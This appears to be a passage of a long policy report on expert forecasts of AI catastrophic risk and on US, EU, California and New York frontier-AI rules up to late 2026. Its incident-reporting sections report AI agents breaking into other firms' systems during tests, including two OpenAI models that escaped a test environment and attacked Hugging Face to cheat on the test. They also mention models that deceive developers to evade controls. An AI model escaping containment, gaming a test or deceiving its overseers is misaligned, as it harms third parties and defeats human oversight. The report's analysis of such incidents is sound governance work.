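The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. Only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models that are now well out of date. But the virologists were wrong even about how novices would do without AI, which is surely the part they knew most about. The superforecasters came closest, though Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. The Delphi panelists were specialists, like the virologists.

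Safeguards on AI can only remove danger that AI adds. In the biorisk study's estimates, AI added 0.95 percentage points of risk and safeguards removed 0.85. If AI actually added a tenth as much, safeguards on AI models could prevent at most about 0.1 points. People who overestimate how much AI helps attackers will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit of rules to prevent that help.

Forecasts tied to practical skill have held up better than those tied to test scores. Parry's panel put the annual risk at 1.3% if half of novices could complete the core tasks, very close to the 1.25% that experts in the earlier biorisk study gave for a world where half of non-experts could make influenza, although making influenza is harder. The two panels therefore roughly agree on how dangerous such a world would be and how much safeguards would help in it. The forecasters misjudged how close the models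 of mid-2025 had brought it. After seeing the results, they expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those figures could well be too low, given how badly the earlier panel underestimated AI's progress on the virology test.

The result changed people's minds less than one might expect. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Originally, a quarter of the panel had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. Compared with that spread, the effect of a safeguard that cuts the risk to a third is small, and it is easy to miss when researchers compare one panel with another. It is easier to detect when the same people estimate the risk with and without the safeguard,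 as they did in the biorisk study.

The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's answers. This is reassuring only to the extent that the results, rather than one another's answers, persuaded them. Experts in a Delphi study on catastrophe have no such results to see, so their estimates can converge without becoming more accurate.

### Which measures experts favour

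Earlier surveys asked about particular measures, and the highest-ranked ones often appear in proposals for AI laws. Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do to 92 experts, and 51 replied. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement. Agreement reached 98% for pre-release risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

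Measures that give the state a role got less support. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), outside audits of models scored 1.8, while registering large training runs with a state body scored 1.1 and notifying one before releasing a powerful model scored 0.9. Lab employees, who made up about half the sample, gave notifying the state 0.5, while academics gave it 1.5. The sample included only 13 academics, so this difference could be due to chance, but lab employees might be expected to support the measure less because their employers would have to do the notifying.

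The 98% agreement is easy to overinterpret. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the survey, and the statements were abstract. It is easy to agree that a lab should commission an audit when nobody has specified who does the auditing or what happens if the model fails, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that more detail would have reduced agreement. A more basic limitation is that agreement measures how many people favour a measure, not how much it would reduce the risk. Respondents might all support a measure that cuts the risk by a hundredth because it is cheap and harmless, but split evenly over one that would halve the risk because it is expensive or gives the state too much power.

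In 2024 another group of researchers came closer to this question by asking 76 experts how effective 27 measures would be. Reports of safety incidents, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release ranked highest, and the experts thought many of the others would also be effective and technically feasible. But they judged whether a measure would reduce the risk, not by how much. The effects of the measures also can't simply be added together, because an audit and a risk assessment may well catch the same dangerous model, in which case having both is little better than having one.

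In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people with knowledge of AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. These goals were more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI accident" but less specific than a particular project. A comparable goal in global health would be "develop cheaper malaria vaccines".

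This question is more useful to a donor than whether a practice is good, because a sensible answer accounts for a goal's impact, how changeable it is and how much money it already has. But an answer doesn't show how much each factor contributed. A respondent might favour a goal because it would make a great difference, because it is easy, or because nobody else is funding it. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* also predates ChatGPT, and a researcher who worked on it has since acknowledged that later events changed the field a great deal and opened several policy windows. Its 2022 answers about what deserved money are now mostly of historical interest.

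*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study for the research organisation RAND, which used 24 US experts to find the most promising legal and policy approaches. The researchers ran the study because it is still uncertain how well such measures work, despite years of effort by governments and companies.

### From "if the law passes" to "because the law passes"

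It would be better to name a specific law and ask forecasters for the chance of catastrophe with and without it. But the difference between the two estimates would be hard to attribute to the law, because the conditions that lead a government to pass it may also affect the risk.

A perfectly accurate forecaster can report a higher risk of catastrophe with a law than without it, even if the law reduces the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 2% chance, and a strict law would halve the risk in either case. If AI is very dangerous, frightening accidents push governments to act, and they pass the law 80% of the time. If it is fairly safe, they pass it 20% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 8.2% in futures with the law (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%) and 5.6% in futures without it (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%).

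Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to imagine that the law passed for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a legislator's illness on the day of a close vote. The Delphi study came fairly close by simply telling experts to assume that mitigations happen. But in its business-as-usual scenario, experts also had to assume that governments do nothing new for five years, which few people would predict.

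Forecasters who are free to predict what governments will do often expect them to react. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants estimated the chance that a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Some thought smaller disasters would lead to protective mandates first. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. In a scenario where AI advances rapidly, the experts attribute about two thirds of all such risk this century to AI. Even perfect AI governance would leave the other third, which comes from causes like nuclear war and natural pandemics.

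Others doubt that governments will manage it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts in 2026, and most thought AI governance was failing. Three quarters expected companies and other non-state bodies to gain leverage over states. One of their main worries was regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

The value of extra effort depends heavily on the chance of adoption. If there is a 50% chance that something like the pragmatic mitigations happens anyway, the risk of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 16.75% on the Delphi panel's figures, halfway between 21.5% and 12%. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption to 60%, which would be an extraordinary success, would lower the risk to 15.8%. That is a cut of about 6%, compared with the 44% difference between the two scenarios, and some of it would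 be due to the companies themselves.

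## How far has AI governance actually moved since 2023?

US federal policy on frontier AI has moved a long way since 2023, in both directions. President Biden made developers report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the requirement on his first day back in office. Less than 18 months later, Trump's officials were influencing who could use the newest models. Presidents and their officials did all of this without Congress, which has passed no law on frontier models. This record supports a high changeability score for presidential policy and a low one for lasting federal law, and the AI Transition Model's score of 55 doesn't describe either well. It is also doubtful how much of the movement came from deliberate effort, because the latest shift followed the release of an alarming new model.

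### From compulsory reporting to voluntary review

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the weights and how the model did in safety tests. The government could not use the order to stop a release. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reports that tech groups still threatened to challenge it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

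For the next year the White House worked against AI regulation, including by the states. A December 2025 order targeted varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and raised the possibility of using federal funds to press states to drop them, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But a president can't repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those that "impose undue burdens", according to AlterNet's *Trump targets 'wrong villain'*. Congress has yet to do so.

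In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. The White House drafted an order on government access to such models, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May but rejected hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes this to reported objections from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version in private. It cut the time agencies have to examine a model before release from 90 days to 30.

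Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a classified test of how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may voluntarily ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

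In the text, the government's 30 days of early access come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition could matter later if a law or rule used it to decide which systems to cover. The order itself changes the official vocabulary, and the AI companies' promises are in a separate accord (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

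| Date | Federal action | What it meant for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | They must report large training runs and safety tests |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes it | The duty to report ends |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | States come under pressure not to regulate them |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump drops a draft order | A voluntary review of up to 90 days never starts |
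| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 | They may offer the government up to 30 days of access |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Anthropic switches both off |
| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Anthropic restores access |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the "super intelligence" order | The official term changes |

### What developers have to do in practice

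No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president couldn't have created a compulsory permit system without an existing or new statute authorising it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But section 3(c) of Trump's order limits only what section 3 authorises. Agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

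On 12 June the department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls usually stop goods or technology from leaving the country, but these also covered foreigners inside the United States, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably determine its users' nationalities. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after the company agreed to steps against misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

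OpenAI was planning an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models at about this time, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for this. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the voluntary framework is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

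The Center for American Progress's view would be weak evidence on its own, because it is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but others with different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the result as an involuntary approval regime, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from Stratfor, a firm that advises businesses on political risk, reaches a similar conclusion. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

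A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that the White House doesn't give approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But two people familiar with the matter said in the same report that the administration was dictating which companies could have early access. Both accounts could be literally true, because the administration could make requests that companies don't dare refuse without formally approving anything.

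So a US company with a new closed model that is very good at hacking has no legal duty to show it to the government before releasing it, but it would be taking a large risk if it didn't, and it should expect to limit the release if officials ask. This conclusion is based on only two companies' experiences in June and July. What has happened since is harder to judge. The administration said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

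This differs from an ordinary licensing regime, in which applicants know the criteria and can usually appeal. It also favours companies with access to the White House. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent when officials previewed the framework. Gao reports that at a meeting on 4 August, presidential advisers told companies the review would not cover open-weight models for now.

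In practice, the rules are therefore strict but narrow. The order's test measures hacking ability, so it could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The order also does little about a model that a company keeps for its own use, because the 30-day period is tied to a planned release.

### What moved policy

A change of president explains the first reversal, in January 2025, but not the second, which happened during Trump's term. The best explanation for the second is Mythos. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that after Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it. Within about two months, Trump had signed an order about the kind of ability Mythos has.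 An AI safety campaigner quoted by NOTUS called it "an immense shift" in tone from a White House that had previously rejected AI safety as a concern.

Staff changes probably helped too. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Sacks had stepped back from daily AI work and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, while Bessent and Lutnick gained influence. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive to Bessent's worries about banks. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent before the June controls. A handful of people could therefore change policy very quickly, which is little use to a small charity that can't reach them.

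A less flattering explanation for the June controls is that the administration may have been readier to punish Anthropic than another company, because it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 counts somewhat against this explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. But officials asked OpenAI for a limited release before launch and forced Anthropic to withdraw models already in use, so they may not have treated the two companies equally.

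The summer's accidents came too late to cause the June order. Shortly before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the UK AI Security Institute warned of deception and autonomous attacks by leading models. These incidents may have made it harder for the White House to back away from reviewing models, but they did not lead it to make the review compulsory. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance was still promoting cooperation with AI companies rather than regulation at the end of September.

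Public opinion doesn't explain the timing either. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. So most of the public favoured rules while the White House was removing them. Such broad support makes a new rule easier to defend, but it had not been enough to produce one.

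The midterm elections of November 2026 came after every order in the table, so they could have affected those orders only if officials were already worried about voters. Some political groups were worried. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI industry's campaign committees were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

This matters for the changeability score because AI governance, like depression care in Yazd, can change while people are trying to change it, even if their efforts aren't the main cause. Campaigners were asking for government testing of frontier models well before April 2026, but much of the change seems to have come from what one model could do. The campaigners' earlier work may still have shaped the response. An official who suddenly wants to review a model needs a test, people to run it and some idea of what to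 do with the results, and a government with none of these may settle for a blunter measure.

### What held it back

Fear of losing to China helped stop the May draft. According to O'Brien, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he would do nothing to endanger its lead. The same fear also gives a government a reason to keep foreigners away from its best models, which the June controls did. Stratfor, however, argues that such limits risk letting Chinese developers win by slowing American ones.

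Industry lobbying probably weakened the order as well as delaying it. Sacks objected to its effect on the industry, and the period of access fell by two thirds between the draft and the final version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the result, but AI companies want different policies. OpenAI prefers one federal standard in place of state laws, while Anthropic supports compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of June some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, because they couldn't tell what the White House would do next.

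The largest campaign-funding network opposed to stricter AI rules is Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million, according to the campaign-finance tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed. Meta put $45 million into fighting state AI bills and another $65 million into two more committees, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports.

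Leading the Future and the Public First network together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. These figures come from The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores lost his primary for a seat in Congress. He said the spending had drawn attention to AI, but other politicians may have concluded that writing such bills is politically risky.

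The industry's record of backing winners is weak evidence of its influence. An article reprinted by the Office of Rep. Lieu reported that 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries had finished had won. But candidates who each already had a 95% chance of winning would be expected to do about as well without the money. Results were poor in closer races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI committees supported in the general election lost, including the one in South Carolina on whom they had spent the most. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of AI and cryptocurrency committees at $250 million and finds that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

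The money may still have had an effect. Its purpose is to discourage legislation, and a donor can do that by frightening incumbents who never face a well-funded opponent. Nobody can count the bills that politicians decided not to introduce. Voters also choose candidates for many other reasons, so a defeat for the industry's candidate isn't necessarily a vote for AI regulation.

Congress would have been slow even without lobbying. In June 2026 Axios described it as frozen on AI as the midterms approached, although members had introduced a bipartisan safety bill in the House. Every unfinished bill lapses when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so opponents only need to delay it. Because a president can sign an order at any time, one who wants quick action has a strong reason to avoid legislation. This is also why so much of US policy now depends on what one president wants.

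### How easily each kind of rule comes undone

A factor that changes easily can usually change back, so funders who care about catastrophic risk need to know which direction governance is likely to move and how long a good rule would last. The changeability score measures neither. Under that score, the removal of Biden's reporting duty would have been as much evidence of changeability as its creation.

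The main kinds of rule differ a great deal in how easily governments can undo them.

| Kind of rule | What it takes to undo it | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A president's signature | Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months |
| Agency decision, such as an export control | A decision by the agency, often under pressure from the White House | The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days |
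| Act of Congress | Majorities in both houses, usually including 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature | Congress has passed no frontier AI law to test |
| EU regulation | A proposal from the European Commission, then agreement from the European Parliament and at least 55% of member states with 65% of the population | The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI |

The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act, even though an EU regulation ought to be among the hardest rules to undo. The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. In 2026, before any of the high-risk rules had applied, Parliament and the 27 member states agreed to postpone these rules to December 2027,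 and to move the rules for AI inside products with their own safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028.

But the EU postponed the high-risk rules without repealing them, and even that took a formal process lasting months, which gave opponents a chance to object. It also kept the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, ended entirely in one afternoon. The European case suggests that a rule is most vulnerable between the day it passes and the day it applies. During that period, the pressure comes mostly from companies that want to avoid the cost of complying. Once companies have paid to comply, they have a reason to want their competitors to do the same.

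A government can also leave a statute in force but stop enforcing it. An AI law needs inspectors and money, just as Roseville's tobacco rule needed police checks. A president who disliked such a law could leave posts empty without asking Congress to repeal it. The time a law stays on the books is therefore an upper limit on how long it does any good.

Some parts of a policy can outlast the order that created them. The Biden administration's institute for testing AI models survived the change of president under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its head was holding technical meetings during the dispute over Anthropic's models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark in the June order gives a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order did, even though the June order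 rejects compulsory licensing. A later president could revoke Order 14409 and still have the tests and the people who know how to run them. Funding this expertise may be a safer investment than campaigning for any particular order.

A single changeability score is also of little use to a funder, because executive orders are easier to change than statutes. If presidential policy scored 85 and federal legislation 25, the average would be 55, which is the score in the AI Transition Model, but that average would mislead anyone deciding which of the two to work on.

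A rough calculation shows how durability could change that decision. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of winning an executive order that lasts 15 months, as Biden's did, or a 10% chance of winning a statute that lasts 20 years. If both are equally strict and take effect immediately, the order provides 0.75 expected years of protection (0.6 × 1.25) and the statute provides two (0.1 × 20), so the statute is the better choice even though it is six times less likely to pass.

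The answer changes if only the next two years matter, because the statute is then worth 0.2 expected years and the order is still worth 0.75. Someone who expects extremely dangerous AI by 2028 therefore has a good reason to concentrate on presidents and their advisers, while someone who expects it in the 2040s should accept years of failure in Congress.

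## How does binding regulation of frontier AI work, and what has it achieved?

The European Union and California have binding rules for frontier developers, and New York's take effect in January 2027. So far the rules have made companies put their safety practices in writing and answer a regulator's questions. They mostly leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no direct evidence yet that they have made a catastrophe less likely. Three bills in Congress are stricter, and one would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

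### What goes into a rule

Every rule needs a trigger that determines whom it covers. Training compute is a common one because developers know it before they know what the model will be able to do. A capability trigger, such as the hacking test in Trump's June 2026 order, is closer to the danger, but somebody has to test the model first. Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model, but not when it uses one internally, whether before release or without ever releasing it. Lawmakers often add a minimum revenue so that the heaviest duties fall on large companies.

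The lightest duty is disclosure. A published safety plan lets employees, customers and journalists notice when a company falls short of it, although the plan alone doesn't make a model safer. A regulator that hears about one company's accident can also warn the others. A duty to assess risks goes further, because a developer that has to test whether a model can help with bioweapons may find a danger it would otherwise have missed. Neither duty prevents a company from releasing a model it has found to be dangerous.

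A safety standard can stop the release of a dangerous model if the regulator knows how safe is safe enough and can tell whether a model meets the standard. Licensing makes developers wait for approval, whereas without it they can release a model when the government's review is delayed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in a proposed federal framework that would make government tests compulsory. The testers could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, a company could release its model without a finished test.

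It also matters who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a market of private testers would have to start from nothing, while there are only about five frontier companies to check. A government team could therefore be faster and more independent. A tester hired by the developer also has a reason to be lenient. But a hostile president can cut a government agency's money and staff more easily than a private industry's.

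A penalty deters a company only if breaking the rule is likely to cost more than following it. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $30 billion breaks one rule for 30 days. This is the most it could have to pay under each law or bill.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Cost to this company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $1 million |
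| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, for defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | $300 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $900 million |

Such a company takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, so a state fine would be tiny compared with the value of releasing a model a week before a competitor. The embarrassment of an official finding might matter more. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts the $1–3 million caps on fines in the state laws with the daily penalties in the federal draft that became the FRONTIER Act.

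### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the law sorts these uses into four levels of risk and bans some, such as social scoring. The rules that matter most for catastrophic risk are in a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

The heaviest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. This category is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes large-scale harm to people's rights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models. A training run of 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed this threshold but not California's threshold of 10²⁶.

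Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter sets out a procedure:

1. The company writes a framework that defines levels of risk and says when a risk is unacceptable.
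2. It considers at least four dangers for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and adds safeguards.
4. If the risk is still unacceptable by the company's own criteria, it does not go ahead.
5. It explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

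If the tests show that a model can talk a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, its developer might block such requests, test the model again and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Another developer with the same results might set a stricter limit and withhold its model. The Code allows both, unless the AI Office decides that the first developer's criteria are too loose. A capable regulator could turn this procedure into something close to a safety standard, but it is mostly paperwork if the regulator is weak.

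The Code also sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident. The company has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days if someone dies. Short deadlines matter most when an incident is still spreading, for example because a model has been stolen or has copied itself to other computers.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Making the Code voluntary probably made it easier to accept, but it also makes compliance harder to compare, because Meta doesn't have to follow the same steps as its competitors.

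### What the EU has done with its powers

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix a problem and restrict or withdraw the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so this is not a licensing regime, but the power to withdraw a model gives them a reason to settle disputes early.

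The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Those whose models have systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, takes this as a sign that the Office expects companies to have used the previous year to prepare. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with model testing.

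A request for information can reveal that a company never did a required test, but a well-written answer may hide that the company did the test badly. To find that out, the Office has to examine the model itself, which takes scarce and expensive experts. The unit responsible has 36 people, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That would be about seven people per company if the unit covered only five frontier companies, but it also has to cover the many other developers above the compute threshold.

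The small team limits how many models the EU can examine closely, but the law could still influence companies whose models aren't examined. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, yet most people declare most of their income, partly because they don't know who will be audited. The AI Office could get a similar effect by examining a few models thoroughly. That works only if companies believe that a serious breach would lead to a large fine, and the Office has had these powers for only four months.

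### Transparency regimes in California and New York

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to assess their models, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee these models and banned the release or use of any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a committee analysis, *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he was concerned about the "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk choosing useless rules if they act before there is good evidence and acting too late if they wait for it.

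The law he signed a year later, SB 53, keeps the earlier bill's documentation requirements but not its ban. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any major change to it. They must also publish a report with each new model, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. The law treats a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is a far lower threshold than a million deaths. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

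SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding but doesn't specify what the company must promise. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked only bad publicity. Now it also risks a fine. But this gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer, so that it contains fewer commitments the company could break.

A dispute soon showed how much depends on the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its own developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for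 long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The accusation does not prove a breach, and only California's attorney general can seek a fine. However, the group could make such a detailed accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework and its report on the model.

Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act before his run for Congress. The original bill would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act doesn't apply until 1 January 2027, so its effects can't be judged yet. The Illinois legislature also passed a frontier safety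 bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California and New York both dropped their strictest provisions between the first bill and the one the governor signed. This fits the general pattern that transparency requirements are easier to pass than limits on risk, so campaigners who get a law passed may have won only the less important provisions.

### Would anyone have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

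In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that their aim was to cheat on the test. It was the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Incident reporting is meant for accidents like this.

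SB 53 might not have required a report of the break-in. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company causes neither. A model that deceives its developer to evade its controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute for months. The EU's Code probably covers the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, loss of control counts without any mention of injury, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

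Near-miss reports are among the most useful that a transparency law can require. Aviation regulators, for example, learn a great deal from planes that almost collide. If an AI law covers only accidents that hurt someone, regulators will see few reports and may conclude that little is going wrong. OpenAI publicly confirmed this break-in, but another company might not disclose a similar one.

### Three bills in Congress

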